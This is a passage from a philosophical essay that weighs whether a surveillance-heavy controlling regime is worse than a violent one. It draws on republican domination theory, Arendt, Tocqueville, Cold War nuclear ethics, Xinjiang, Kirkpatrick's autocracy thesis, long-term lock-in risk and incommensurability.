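Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who runs through a city park every evening. Any two people living nearby could successfully attack her together, but none could do so alone. Even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it unless each knew that the other wanted to and both saw how to do it. In a healthy society neither is likely to find out what the other wants, because asking around would be risky. So the two don't dominate her, although they might come to. If they did share that knowledge and a plan, they would be what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team, and would dominate her even if they never attacked. White customers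 in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century were such a team, because each knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer.

Pettit now puts the distinction more simply. You are dominated if an existing agent could interfere with you, but not if it is only possible that such an agent will come into being.

This seems a good answer, though the distinction is a fine one. Lovett and Pettit discuss a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him by working together. The masters don't dominate him until they have a way of coordinating, but Lovett and Pettit admit that he may still have good reason to fear them. He might not care much about the difference. The dispute also continues, as Kolodny reports in *Replies* that Elena Icardi argues his criticisms don't apply to Gädeke's version of republicanism.

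The objection hardly matters for the controlling regime, though, because a secret police force is an existing agent with staff and files, and it knows what it can do. The park example also helps explain what this regime takes away. Would-be protesters, like would-be muggers, have to find out who would join them. Lovett and Pettit note that citizens may lose the power to resist when the authorities intimidate them. If the state reads everyone's messages, even asking a friend is dangerous, so its subjects lose the collective power that might have checked it. People in a district that the violent regime ignores can at least talk to each other about resisting.

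Kolodny says instead that the real wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks the people involved must be aware of subordination, whereas someone can be dominated without knowing it. After reunification, many East Germans read their Stasi files and learned that a friend or colleague had informed on them for years. On Pettit's view, they had all along been less free than they thought. Kolodny would have more difficulty explaining what was wrong with their situation before they found out, unless he appealed to something other than subordination.

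### Arendt and the camps

Domination comes in degrees, and it usually ends when the regime falls. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt described a more extreme form. She argued that total domination aims to remove spontaneity, the human power to begin something new that nobody could have predicted from the circumstances. People without it would only react, like Pavlov's dog, and would be much alike.

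In her view, the concentration camps were laboratories for finding out whether this could be done. She describes three steps. The camps first destroyed the prisoner as a legal person, by holding people outside the law who had done nothing to cause it. They then destroyed him as a moral person. He couldn't be a martyr if nobody would ever learn how he died, and the guards might force him to choose which of his friends or children would be killed. Finally, they destroyed his individuality through the journey in packed cattle trucks, the shaved head and carefully calculated torture. *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers ?* (Bouvier, 2024) connects this account with Arendt's repeated use of the image of hell. Arendt considered calling the book "The Three Pillars of Hell" and described the prisoner as a living corpse, for whom life and death were no longer distinct.

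A regime that could do this to everybody would plausibly be worse than one that kills a few people in every thousand, because hardly anyone would benefit from surviving. But prisoners in the camps usually kept more of themselves than Arendt's description suggests. Prisoners at Treblinka and Sobibor organized revolts in 1943. Tzvetan Todorov's *Facing the Extreme*, a study of moral life in the camps, collects many cases of prisoners who shared food or cared for the sick. Arendt herself thought that no regime could entirely remove spontaneity outside the camps, because it is bound up with life itself.

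It is even less clear that her argument applies to a regime with little terror. She called terror the essence of totalitarian rule, and each of her three steps requires extreme violence. In a 1966 preface, she said that the Soviet Union could no longer be called totalitarian in the strict sense, and cited the recovery of the arts since Stalin's death as the clearest sign. Yet the Soviet state still censored books, ran informers and refused people permission to leave. By her standard, late East Germany would probably have been a one-party dictatorship, which she thought was bad but did not destroy human nature.

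One passage in the book suggests that a regime could get close to total domination by watching people. Arendt wrote that the tsarist secret police drew diagrams on filing cards of a suspect's friends and of people who knew only those friends, and that only the size of the cards limited the method. Modern police, she wrote, dream of one giant map that shows who is related to whom, and how intimately, for the whole population. She thought such a map was possible in theory, though technically difficult. But in her account it would support terror rather than replace it, because its main use would be to let the police make a person vanish along with everyone who remembered him.

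### Tocqueville's mild despotism

Alexis de Tocqueville comes closer to describing the controlling regime. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he compares two kinds of despotism that closely resemble the two regimes in this report. He says the Roman emperors often took people's property or lives, but their tyranny fell very heavily on a few and left most people alone. Despotism in a democratic age, he says, would be more extensive and milder, and would "degrade men without tormenting them."

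Tocqueville imagines a huge, protective government that provides for people's needs, manages their main affairs and covers society with a network of small, complicated rules. It rarely forces people to act, but constantly hinders them from acting. It softens and guides their wills more than it breaks them, until the nation is a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as shepherd. People who seldom make their own decisions gradually lose the ability to do so. Tocqueville thinks this could happen even if they elected their rulers, though he says it would be worse under rulers who answered to nobody.

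This argument doesn't depend on camps, so it fills the gap that Arendt leaves. But Tocqueville was predicting a future he couldn't observe, mostly from the growth of central administration in Europe. His claim is also hard to test by asking people, because someone whose abilities had withered might not miss them. We can instead look at what people did when they got the chance. After forty years of Communist rule, East Germans and Czechoslovaks held mass protests in 1989 and within weeks were running committees and negotiating with governments, so they hadn't lost the ability to act together. That counts against the idea that a few decades of control are enough to destroy that ability. But it doesn't show what two centuries would do, and the control was incomplete, since many East Germans could watch West German television every evening.

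### Risking mass death

During the Cold War, a few philosophers were willing to risk an enormous number of deaths to avoid total rule. The best known was Karl Jaspers, Arendt's former teacher, who argued for this in a 1958 book translated as *The Future of Mankind*. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, says that Jaspers gave equal weight to the dangers of nuclear war and totalitarianism, and rejected surrendering to either to escape the other. Jaspers thought getting rid of the bomb wasn't worth it "at the cost of eliminating a truly human life". He held that people may risk their existence, even everyone's, for a life worth living, because existence without freedom lacks what makes it worth protecting.

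Jaspers sometimes went further, and wrote that a person who doesn't grow in freedom forfeits the right to live. That can't be right, because it would mean that the people a dictator crushed most completely had the weakest claim to protection from him. Jaspers's argument doesn't need this claim, but it does need the premise that total rule would leave nobody a life worth having. He was picturing total rule in its complete form, in which technology would consume people entirely. At times he also treated it as something that might last. In 1949 he asked whether mankind would first pass through the destruction of liberty "for an unpredictable period" (quoted in Schelkshorn 2026, *In the Shadow of Modern Colonialism*).

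The American philosopher Sidney Hook argued, notably against Bertrand Russell in *The New Leader* in 1958, that the West would probably avoid both nuclear war and Soviet rule if it was visibly ready to fight. He also held that people who would give up anything to stay alive would end up betraying everyone and everything else. A contributor to *The Cold War and the West*, a 1962 symposium in *Partisan Review*, likewise denied that survival is better than non-existence whatever moral sacrifices it requires, and compared those who disagreed to people who behave like beasts in the rush for the lifeboats.

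This premise is weaker than Jaspers's and easier to accept. There are things a decent person won't do to survive, such as pushing a child out of a lifeboat. But a limit on how people may act is little evidence of what life under a dictator is worth. A man who surrenders to save his city hasn't done anything like pushing a child out of a lifeboat. He may have condemned his grandchildren to live under the regime. That is serious, but whether it was worth it depends on what their lives will be like.

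Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* thinks the saying "better to die on one's feet than to live on one's knees" is badly out of place in a nuclear war. Communities that fought to the death in the past could at least answer their killers' cruelty with courage, whereas the bomb would kill millions in a few seconds. This contributor also thinks the real choice is how to balance two risks, nuclear war and Communist expansion, since no policy would remove the danger of war. Someone who accepts a small risk of mass death to avoid probable domination only has to think that an unfree life is much worse than a free one, not that it is worthless.

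In October 1945 Russell wrote in the popular magazine *Cavalcade* that he would prefer "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to worldwide rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, describes how his position then changed. Russell wanted a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join under threat of war. Over the next three years he developed a utilitarian argument that a small nuclear war fought while only America had the bomb would be less bad than a much larger one later. By 1959 he was arguing that nuclear war could achieve no policy goal and that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally.

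Lackey calls the choice between a one-sided nuclear war and world domination by the Kremlin a false dilemma. The war would probably not have prevented Kremlin domination. The United States had at most fifty atomic bombs in 1948 and little ability to deliver them. Lackey thinks an attack would have massacred Russian civilians and then brought the Red Army into Western Europe.

Russell's reversal doesn't show that he had come to think better of total rule, because the weapons had also changed. When asked in 1959, he said that he would have used the bomb on the Russians, and that the early bombs were not nearly as bad as modern ones. So he may have believed throughout that avoiding total rule was worth a terrible war but not the end of civilization. That view is much closer to the comparison between the two regimes than Jaspers's argument is, because a war with a few dozen bombs would have left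 most people alive.

But Russell's example is a government like that of the Nazis, which would have murdered people on a vast scale. Jaspers also had Nazi and Soviet rule in mind. Both men were comparing mass death in war with a regime that combined control and mass death. Someone can prefer the risk of war to such a regime without believing that control alone is worse than killing.

### Lives under such rule

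The premise that life without freedom isn't worth protecting can be tested against the lives of people who lived without it, such as Jaspers. The Nazis barred him from teaching and publishing, and he stayed in Heidelberg with his Jewish wife until American troops arrived in 1945. They kept poison ready in case the police came to deport her. They were evidently prepared to die rather than be sent to a camp, but not just because they lived under a dictatorship. He kept writing philosophy, and it would be strange to say that his life in those years wasn't truly human.

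In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), Václav Havel, the Czech playwright who later became president, described everyday life under a regime that killed few people. In his example, a greengrocer puts a sign in his window that says "Workers of the world, unite!" He doesn't believe it and his customers don't read it. He displays it because he could get into trouble if he didn't, and by doing so he adds to the pressure on everyone else. Havel considered this degrading because the system makes people help maintain it. But he also thought the greengrocer could take the sign down one day and accept the consequences. The essay assumes that people under such a regime still have lives, and consciences worth appealing to.

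McMahan and Kenny believed that most people under Soviet rule had lives worth living, and these cases support them. The cases are somewhat selective, because philosophers and playwrights can keep doing much of their work in private, and people whom a regime broke completely seldom wrote about it. Even so, it is very hard to believe that most East Germans or Czechs had nothing left worth protecting. Without the strong premise, total control can still be worse than a massacre, but only because of how much it takes, from how many people, and for how long.

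### Social death

In "Genocide and Social Death" (2003), the American philosopher Claudia Card argued that genocide differs from other mass murder because it destroys a group's social vitality, the relationships within and between generations that give its members an identity and much of the meaning of their lives. She called this loss "social death", a term she took from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who used it for slaves cut off from their ancestors and descendants. Survivors of a genocide may lose the language, customs and projects that they would have passed on. Card thought social death was not necessarily a less extreme harm than physical death.

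Social death can happen without killing. A state could end a people within two generations by taking its children away at birth, banning its language and scattering the adults, even if everyone died of old age. The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers similar methods. Only one of the five acts it lists is killing, and two others are preventing births within the group and transferring its children to another group.

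Total control can destroy a people's culture without killing anyone, and a count of deaths misses that loss. Suppose the violent regime kills 100,000 members of a minority of one million, while the controlling regime kills none of them but ensures that no child grows up speaking the minority's language or practising its religion. After the massacre, the 900,000 survivors can mourn their dead together and bring up their children as they choose. Under the controlling regime, eventually nobody will remember what was lost. It isn't obvious that the massacre is worse for the minority as a people, although it is far worse for the 100,000 who die. However, the loss of a language, unlike a death, can sometimes be reversed.

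Total control does not always cause social death in Card's sense. East Germans kept their language, families and churches, and the Stasi had no plan to dissolve them as a people. Card's argument applies most clearly to regimes that use control to assimilate a minority.

### Xinjiang

China's treatment of the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in its far western region of Xinjiang is the hardest recent case. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment based partly on interviews with 40 people who had lived there. The office found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention between 2017 and 2019 in what the government calls vocational education and training centres, and said this may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects the findings, describes the centres as a measure against terrorism, and says all the trainees had graduated by the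 end of 2019.

The UN office interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang. About two thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, including beatings while strapped to a chair. Some said they had to sing patriotic songs for hours and were not allowed to pray or speak their own language. The office also found credible indications of forced birth control. Xinjiang had 243 sterilizations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole, and its birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019.

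Much of this resembles what Arendt and Card describe. The authorities held people without trial, often for lawful things such as wearing a veil, and tried to change what they believed. Restricting a group's births, language and worship together threatens its survival as a group. But the UN office did not call this genocide, and 40 interviews can't show how many people the detention affected or how much of Uyghur social life has survived. Former detainees also gave detailed, critical accounts of their treatment, so the centres didn't reduce them to Pavlov's dogs.

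The UN office gave no estimate of deaths. People have died in custody, but there is no evidence of massacres on the scale of Amin's Uganda. Xinjiang therefore belongs with the controlling regimes if we count only killings, but the level of violence there is clearly not low. A regime can kill very few people and still use violence against hundreds of thousands. Beating, rape and forced sterilization are violence, and so is dragging someone from her home and locking her up for a year.

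Xinjiang is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that control as such is worse than killing. Shklar would condemn the centres as cruel, and Rodin counts bodily integrity among the interests that people may defend with lethal force. Someone who cares only about violence already has ample reason to think the regime there is terrible. The Chinese government also watches most people in Shanghai, but it doesn't intern or forcibly sterilize them. Their situation is a better test of whether control with little violence could be worse than a massacre.

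## The case that permanence decides

Some writers think the most important fact about a bad regime is whether it allows change. People who survive a cruel ruler can build something better, but only if the regime falls. During the Cold War, American conservatives used a version of this argument to decide which dictators to support. Philosophers and economists who study the very long term have since applied it to regimes that might last for thousands of years.

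### Kirkpatrick's two kinds of autocracy

The Cold War version comes from Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist who later became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations. In *Dictatorships & Double Standards* (1979), she accused the Carter administration of helping to replace two friendly autocrats, the Shah of Iran and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, with worse rulers.

She distinguished traditional autocrats like these two from revolutionary ones, mainly Communists. Traditional autocrats tolerate poverty and brutality but don't disturb people's habits of work, worship and family life. Revolutionary regimes claim "jurisdiction over the whole life of the society" and try to remake it. She added that traditional autocracies sometimes become democracies, as Spain and Portugal were then doing, but no Communist society ever had.

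She counted refugees as evidence that people find revolutionary regimes harder to live under. She wrote that by the end of 1978 more than six million people had fled countries with Marxist governments. More than a million had left Cuba, one for every nine inhabitants, compared with about 35,000 each from Argentina, Brazil and Chile.

But refugee numbers are a poor measure of control. People also flee war, hunger and massacre, and Cubans had a rich neighbour that let them in. A regime that fully controls its borders produces almost no refugees. East Germany lost around three million people before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 and very few afterwards, though life there had not become freer. Kirkpatrick also claimed that traditional societies "create no refugees", yet in the 1980s hundreds of thousands fled El Salvador and Guatemala, whose armies were fighting Marxist rebels.

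She thought habit explained part of the difference, because people who grow up with the miseries of traditional life learn to cope with them. This is an argument against sudden change, not against control, since an East German born in 1960 had also grown up with his country's miseries. If familiarity makes misery bearable, a controlling regime should become easier to bear the longer it lasts, which counts against the view that its long life makes it worse.

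Her examples also don't separate control from killing. The revolutionary regimes she discusses include China and Cambodia, which controlled people's lives and also killed millions. She mentions Idi Amin and François Duvalier, the dictator of Haiti, only alongside Stalin and Pol Pot, as monsters whom either kind of autocracy can occasionally produce. She therefore sets aside the regimes that killed on a large scale without controlling much. Someone could agree with her that Communist states were worse than the Shah's Iran and still have no view on whether control is worse than massacre.

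### Walzer and failed totalitarianism

Michael Walzer answered this line of argument twice. *Totalitarianism vs. Authoritarianism* (Dissent, 1981) opens with his remark that political theorists fear having their concepts taken over for partisan uses, and that most of those who first developed the idea of totalitarianism had lived to see this happen. In *On Failed Totalitarianism* (Dissent, 1983), he argued that the Communist countries of the time were failed attempts at total rule. *What Has Happened to Totalitarianism?* (Time, 1986) describes the condition he had in mind as tired bureaucratic rule with a hollow ideology, where people conform without believing. According to a Kirkus review (1983) of a collection containing the essay, Walzer saw totalitarianism as a kind of anti-utopia that serves as a model for authoritarian rulers, not as a separate type of regime.

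If Walzer was right, no existing regime had destroyed every centre of opposition, and the case for permanence loses a premise. People had thought total rule irreversible because they expected it to destroy all such centres. Time magazine gave examples of what had survived, including an independent church in Poland, small private businesses in Hungary and a jazz section of the Czechoslovak musicians' union. The magazine still defended the distinction, because only the Communist states aspired to total control.

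Time also recognized that the regimes might be reversible if control could decay. But it suggested that they might have found a new balance, conceding some space to society and ruling at a level of violence that was "sustainable indefinitely". Most of the regimes fell within five years. The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, writing in the same collection as Walzer, came closer to predicting this when he took the Polish trade union Solidarity as evidence that such a system could collapse from within.

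### What 1989 to 1991 tested

Most of Kirkpatrick's comparative predictions proved correct. She thought Argentina, Brazil and Chile were more likely to liberalize than Cuba, Taiwan than China, South Korea than North Korea, and Zaire than Angola. By 1996 Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Taiwan and South Korea were all choosing their leaders in free elections, while Cuba, China and North Korea were not. Her prediction about Zaire failed, since the country was by then sliding into civil war.

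Her broader claim proved much less accurate. She had written that the history of the century gave no reason to expect totalitarian regimes to transform themselves, but between 1989 and 1991 Communist rule ended across Eastern Europe and in the Soviet Union. In *The Pulverization of Marxism-Leninism*, the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis observed that Moscow's system had collapsed in two years "without the aid of foreign barbarians", whereas the Roman Empire had taken three centuries to fall.

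Avineri (1991) concluded that internal forces had caused the collapse and that Kirkpatrick was therefore "totally misguided". He instead distinguished left-wing totalitarianism, which could change from within, from right-wing totalitarianism, which only war had ended. But the main right-wing cases are Hitler's Germany and Mussolini's Italy, and both lost a world war before anyone could see how their regimes would change over time.

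Kirkpatrick's defenders could reply that the causes weren't all internal. Crisis Magazine's *Dictatorships and Single Standards*, for example, credits Western resolve. The dispute may never end, because the motives are almost certainly too complex to unravel fully, as Jon Elster warned in London Review of Books' *When Communism dissolves*. But no foreign army overthrew the Soviet government, so at least that regime was never locked in.

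The satellite states are harder to interpret because Moscow decided several of their outcomes. Soviet troops crushed attempts at change in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so the cases behind Kirkpatrick's claim that no Communist society had become a democracy were not all independent. Once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that he wouldn't send tanks, the satellite governments fell within months of each other.

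An essay in The American Interest, written about 35 years after Kirkpatrick's, judges her "more right than wrong". It argues that authoritarian rulers tolerated businessmen, clergy and officials who owed them nothing and could take over later, while totalitarian rulers eliminated everyone who might replace them. In Soviet-style regimes this meant killing, imprisoning or exiling roughly 10 percent of the population.

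According to this essay, Kirkpatrick missed that Eastern Europe had already changed by 1980. The secret police had stopped trying to transform society and now worked to preserve it. Officials no longer feared for their lives, but they wanted wealth and security they could pass on to their children, and by pursuing these they unintentionally brought down the system. The essay describes their rule as low-intensity oppression of the whole population, in contrast to authoritarian regimes, which oppressed a small, politically active group much more severely.

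This is close to the contrast between the controlling and the violent regime, but it also shows how hard the two are to separate over time. East European rulers could govern mildly in the 1980s partly because an earlier generation had killed or driven out their rivals. Even a few survivors could make a difference. According to the essay, the Czech lands had about 2,000 dissidents and Slovakia only a handful, and real democracy reached Slovakia a decade later.

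Argentina and Czechoslovakia show the risk of relying on judgements about permanence. In 1979 Argentina's military junta was making its opponents disappear, and a national commission later documented almost 9,000 cases. The Czechoslovak regime by then killed very few people, but it supervised most people's work, reading and travel. An observer who thought only the Argentine regime could change might have called the Czechoslovak one worse for that reason. The junta left power in 1983, after losing the Falklands War, but the Czechoslovak Communists also left power six years later, in 1989.

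### A thousand years

The fall of the Soviet Union doesn't show that every totalitarian state must fall. In excerpts posted on Econlib (2005) from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. He asks whether this was inherent or accidental. If it was accidental, later rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

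Caplan thinks the main difficulty for a totalitarian state is succession, because it lasts only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either let its future leaders learn from them and be demoralized by what they see, or fall behind. A world government would have no rivals and so wouldn't face this dilemma.

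In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, also quotes his estimates of 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall and 25 percent if it falls to one. These figures are consistent only if he thinks the chance of a single world state is at most about one in five, and they imply that almost all of the risk he sees comes from political unification. He admits that the estimate involves a lot of guesswork. On Econlib he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over campaigns against global warming and asteroids ending in totalitarianism.

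Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but Caplan says in the abstract of *The totalitarian threat* that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, rulers who only wanted to last could do without most of the killing, and a permanent regime might look more like the controlling regime than like Stalin's.

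In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats this possibility as a kind of existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example. Another is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form. He calls such a dystopia enforced if a small group wants it and imposes it on everyone else. Ord groups unrecoverable dystopias with extinction because either would permanently prevent almost everything good that humanity might have achieved.

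80,000 Hours calls the enforced kind stable totalitarianism and describes it as "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction". To ruin the entire future, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. The profile gives a 25 percent chance that technology, particularly AI, will make such entrenchment possible over roughly the next century, then a 25 percent chance that someone will try and a 5 percent chance that they will succeed. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.3 percent. If that risk stayed the same for ten centuries, the total would be about 3 percent. This is not far from Caplan's figure, though the two estimates describe slightly different events.

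### The argument in steps

Applied to the two regimes, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive now.
2. A locked-in regime that ruled the world would govern nearly all of them.
3. They would lose much of what makes a life good, and nothing they did could get it back.
4. Harm to future people matters as much as harm to people alive today.
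5. Losses to different people add up, so enough of them can outweigh any limited number of deaths.
6. When a violent regime falls, the survivors and their descendants can build something better.
7. So a locked-in controlling regime is worse than a violent regime that falls, even if it kills nobody.

The fifth step is probably the most controversial, since it relies on aggregation. Someone who thinks that no number of censored newspapers could outweigh a murder will reject it, however many centuries the censorship lasts. Ord's idea of potential supports an argument that relies less on adding up harms. People under any government make moral mistakes, including some they don't yet recognize, and a society that can change may discover and correct them. A locked-in regime would preserve its founders' mistakes along with its own crimes. But this argument doesn't establish how many murders the ability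 to correct mistakes could outweigh.

The sixth step assumes that the violence ends when the regime does, but Kirkpatrick gives a reason to doubt this. She says authority in a traditional autocracy depends on personal ties to the ruler, so the whole structure collapses when he goes, and democrats rarely take over. Iran is a strong example, since the republic that replaced the Shah's regime was still massacring protesters almost 47 years later. Nicaragua is a weaker one. Kirkpatrick expected the Sandinistas to build a totalitarian state, but they lost an election in 1990 and handed over the presidency. Their leader did later return to power and become a dictator.

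A critic in The New York Review of Books made the related point against Kirkpatrick that in countries such as Argentina, Brazil and El Salvador, the army held power as an institution, so the leaders could change without changing who ruled. Suppose the invented violent regime falls after twenty years and another general sets up an identical one. If this continues for two centuries, the country will suffer ten massacres on average, and the short life of each regime is little comfort.

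Permanence therefore makes a bad situation worse by prolonging it, but it doesn't determine which situation is worse to begin with. If a controlling regime and a series of massacres would both go on for ever, we would still have to compare a century of one with a century of the other.

### Irreversible for whom

A massacre is permanent for the people it kills, since no change of government will bring any of the 100,000 back, whereas a person released from surveillance at fifty may have thirty good years left. If irreversibility is what makes something terrible, death is the clearest example. A defender of the permanence view therefore has to explain why irreversible changes to a society should matter more than irreversible changes to a person.

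The best explanation is that an irreversible change to a society affects many more people. A society doesn't have a life to lose in the way its members do. Lock-in is bad because one generation after another has to live with it. The argument therefore depends on how many people are affected and how bad each of their lives is, rather than on permanence itself.

For any one person, a regime is permanent if it outlasts her. The hypothetical controlling regime has a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year, so someone born under it who lives to eighty has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it end. The violent regime has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, so for someone born under it who lives to eighty, that chance is less than 2 percent. A regime can therefore take away most people's chance of a free life without being locked in. If it were locked in, their own lives might be much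 the same, but they would also know that their grandchildren had no chance of a free life.

### Milder or harsher with time

Permanent rulers needn't always rule in the same way. Stalin's successors closed most of the camps, and if the Communist Party had stayed in power for another thousand years, it might have become milder still. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that any change in institutions or values could offer a way out of totalitarian control. The argument for treating permanent rule like extinction therefore applies only to a regime that stays bad forever, which is less likely than one that just stays in power.

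But a permanent regime could also become harsher, and nobody could stop a future ruler who decided to kill. If the chance of a massacre were only 0.5 percent a year, the regime would be more than 99 percent likely to commit at least one over a thousand years, so a low death toll in the first century would be weak evidence about the next nine. Rulers who can detect every plot may have no need for massacres, which would lower the yearly chance. However, Caplan's account suggests that the worst killers of the twentieth century were often trying to remake people, not just to stay in power. I think the risk of later massacres is a better argument for fearing permanence than the comparison with extinction, because it applies even if killing is much worse than control.

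### Compared with extinction

Permanent totalitarianism would probably be worse than extinction only if it made most lives not worth living. 80,000 Hours is thinking of regimes that rule by mass violence and terror, and some of these could plausibly be worse than extinction. This is much less plausible for a controlling regime that kills few people, since most of its subjects would probably have lives worth living, as McMahan argued about Soviet domination.

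Ord's standard is easier to meet, because it compares the dystopia with what humanity could otherwise have achieved. Suppose a life in a good future is worth 100 units and a life under permanent control is worth 40. Extinction would then lose all of that value, and permanent control would lose 60 percent of it. That is an enormous loss even though nobody wishes they were dead. Whether it counts as destroying humanity's potential depends on how much has to be lost and on whether 40 is the right number.

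Comparing regimes with extinction also gives very little weight to the violent regime's killings, since a massacre of 100,000 people leaves humanity's long-term potential almost untouched. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that the great catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Anyone who finds that an unacceptable way to talk about mass murder has a reason to doubt that only long-term potential matters.

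Cremer and Kemp's main objection is that researchers have combined two subjects that should be separate. Extinction ethics is about whether and why the end of humanity would be bad, while what they call existential ethics is about which forms of society are better or worse. Under most moral theories, extinction should be avoided, but the theories differ widely on what a good society is. If both subjects are called existential risk, a disputed judgement about societies can seem to have the same near-universal support as the judgement that extinction is bad. They note that the media have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as the chance that humanity will die out.

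They also argue that Ord's plan is circular. He wants humanity to reduce existential risks to a very low level before it takes its time deciding what its potential is. But a permanent dystopia is one of those risks, and we can't identify dystopias without already having some view about what is valuable.

How we rank the two outcomes does depend on such views. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born. On her view, there might be little wrong with extinction if everyone freely decided to have no children, whereas a permanent dictatorship would harm people forever. Someone who thinks it very important that future people exist could rank extinction as worse, provided life under the dictatorship was worth living.

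The objection is weaker against the worst cases than against a mild controlling regime. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would tell us to avoid, and a world state that permanently tortured most of its subjects would surely be one. But people who value order and comfort might disagree with people who value independence about whether the mild regime is a dystopia.

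### Durable but not permanent

Ord calls a dystopia a dark age, not a true existential catastrophe, if it leaves humanity's chances intact when it ends. A controlling regime that lasts 200 years and then falls is a dark age in this sense, so the comparison with extinction gives no reason to call it worse than a violent regime. Its duration still counts against it, but only because more people have to live under it for longer.

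A regime might, however, become permanent before it falls. Suppose both invented regimes have a 0.05 percent chance each year of becoming permanent, perhaps because of some new technology. In any given year, the controlling regime is ten times as likely to end as to become permanent, so its chance of eventually becoming permanent is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The violent regime is a hundred times as likely to end as to become permanent, so its chance is about 1 percent. The controlling regime might well have a higher yearly chance too, since it already has the staff and files.

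How much those 8 percentage points matter depends on whether the permanent regime rules one country or the whole world. A permanent regime in one country of 50 million would be a disaster for its subjects and their descendants, but it would leave more than eight billion people outside, and foreign governments might still be able to end it. A permanent world government would leave nobody outside. Caplan's figures suggest that this difference is crucial, and he warns that people who want the world's countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that unification may be the greater threat.

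## The case against ranking the two

The arguments about killing, control and permanence lead to different conclusions about which regime is worse, but they all depend on one being worse than the other. Perhaps neither is, because life and political freedom may be too different to weigh against each other, or because it may be a mistake to add up wrongs done to different people. Another worry, a political one, is that rulers who kill few people will use any ranking to advertise themselves.

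### Neither worse nor equal

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

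The same reasoning applies to the two regimes if someone has thought hard about the invented pair and can't call either worse. Suppose the controlling regime stops opening letters from abroad, which makes it slightly better. If the two regimes had been equally bad, the controlling regime would now be better than the violent one. But it is hard to believe that such a small change could settle a comparison involving 100,000 deaths. If the controlling regime still isn't better, the original two weren't equally bad, and since neither was worse, they are incommensurable.

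Someone who thinks killing is worse will reject the starting point, and the argument gives her no reason to change her mind. The argument also moves, near its end, from "not clearly better" to "not better", which doesn't follow. We may know too little about life under the two regimes to see which is worse. Or "worse" may be vague, as the philosopher John Broome thinks such words are. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. Likewise, there may be no definite answer to which regime is worse.

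In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and their fields are too different for them to have been exactly equally creative, but she thinks we can still compare them. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes the typical hard case as one where each item is better in some relevant respects and there is no obvious truth about how they compare overall. The two regimes seem to fit this description, since the violent one leaves most people freer and the controlling one leaves more people alive.

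### Ten deaths against a century

But some comparisons between life and freedom are easy. Suppose the violent regime killed ten people and otherwise left everyone alone, while the controlling regime ran every detail of 50 million lives for a century. Nearly everyone would say the century of control was worse. Someone who disagrees because they believe no amount of unfreedom can outweigh one killing is still ranking the two. At the other extreme, a massacre of half the population is plainly worse than a year of mild censorship.

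We can often tell which of two things is worse without being able to say by how much. So we may be able to rank the two regimes even if life and freedom have no common unit that would let us say how many years of censorship equal one death.

Chang uses easy cases to argue that the hard ones are comparable too. Her argument here would start with the regime that kills ten people and add one death at a time until the total reaches 100,000. She thinks such a small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. So if the regimes are comparable at ten deaths, they are comparable at eleven, and so on up to 100,000. If neither is worse at that point and they aren't equal, they must be on a par.

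Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a man with a full head of hair can never go bald, because losing one hair never makes the difference. Chang denies that "comparable" is vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails. His objection matters less for the two regimes than it might seem, because the easy cases have an answer whether the hard ones are vague, on a par or truly incomparable.

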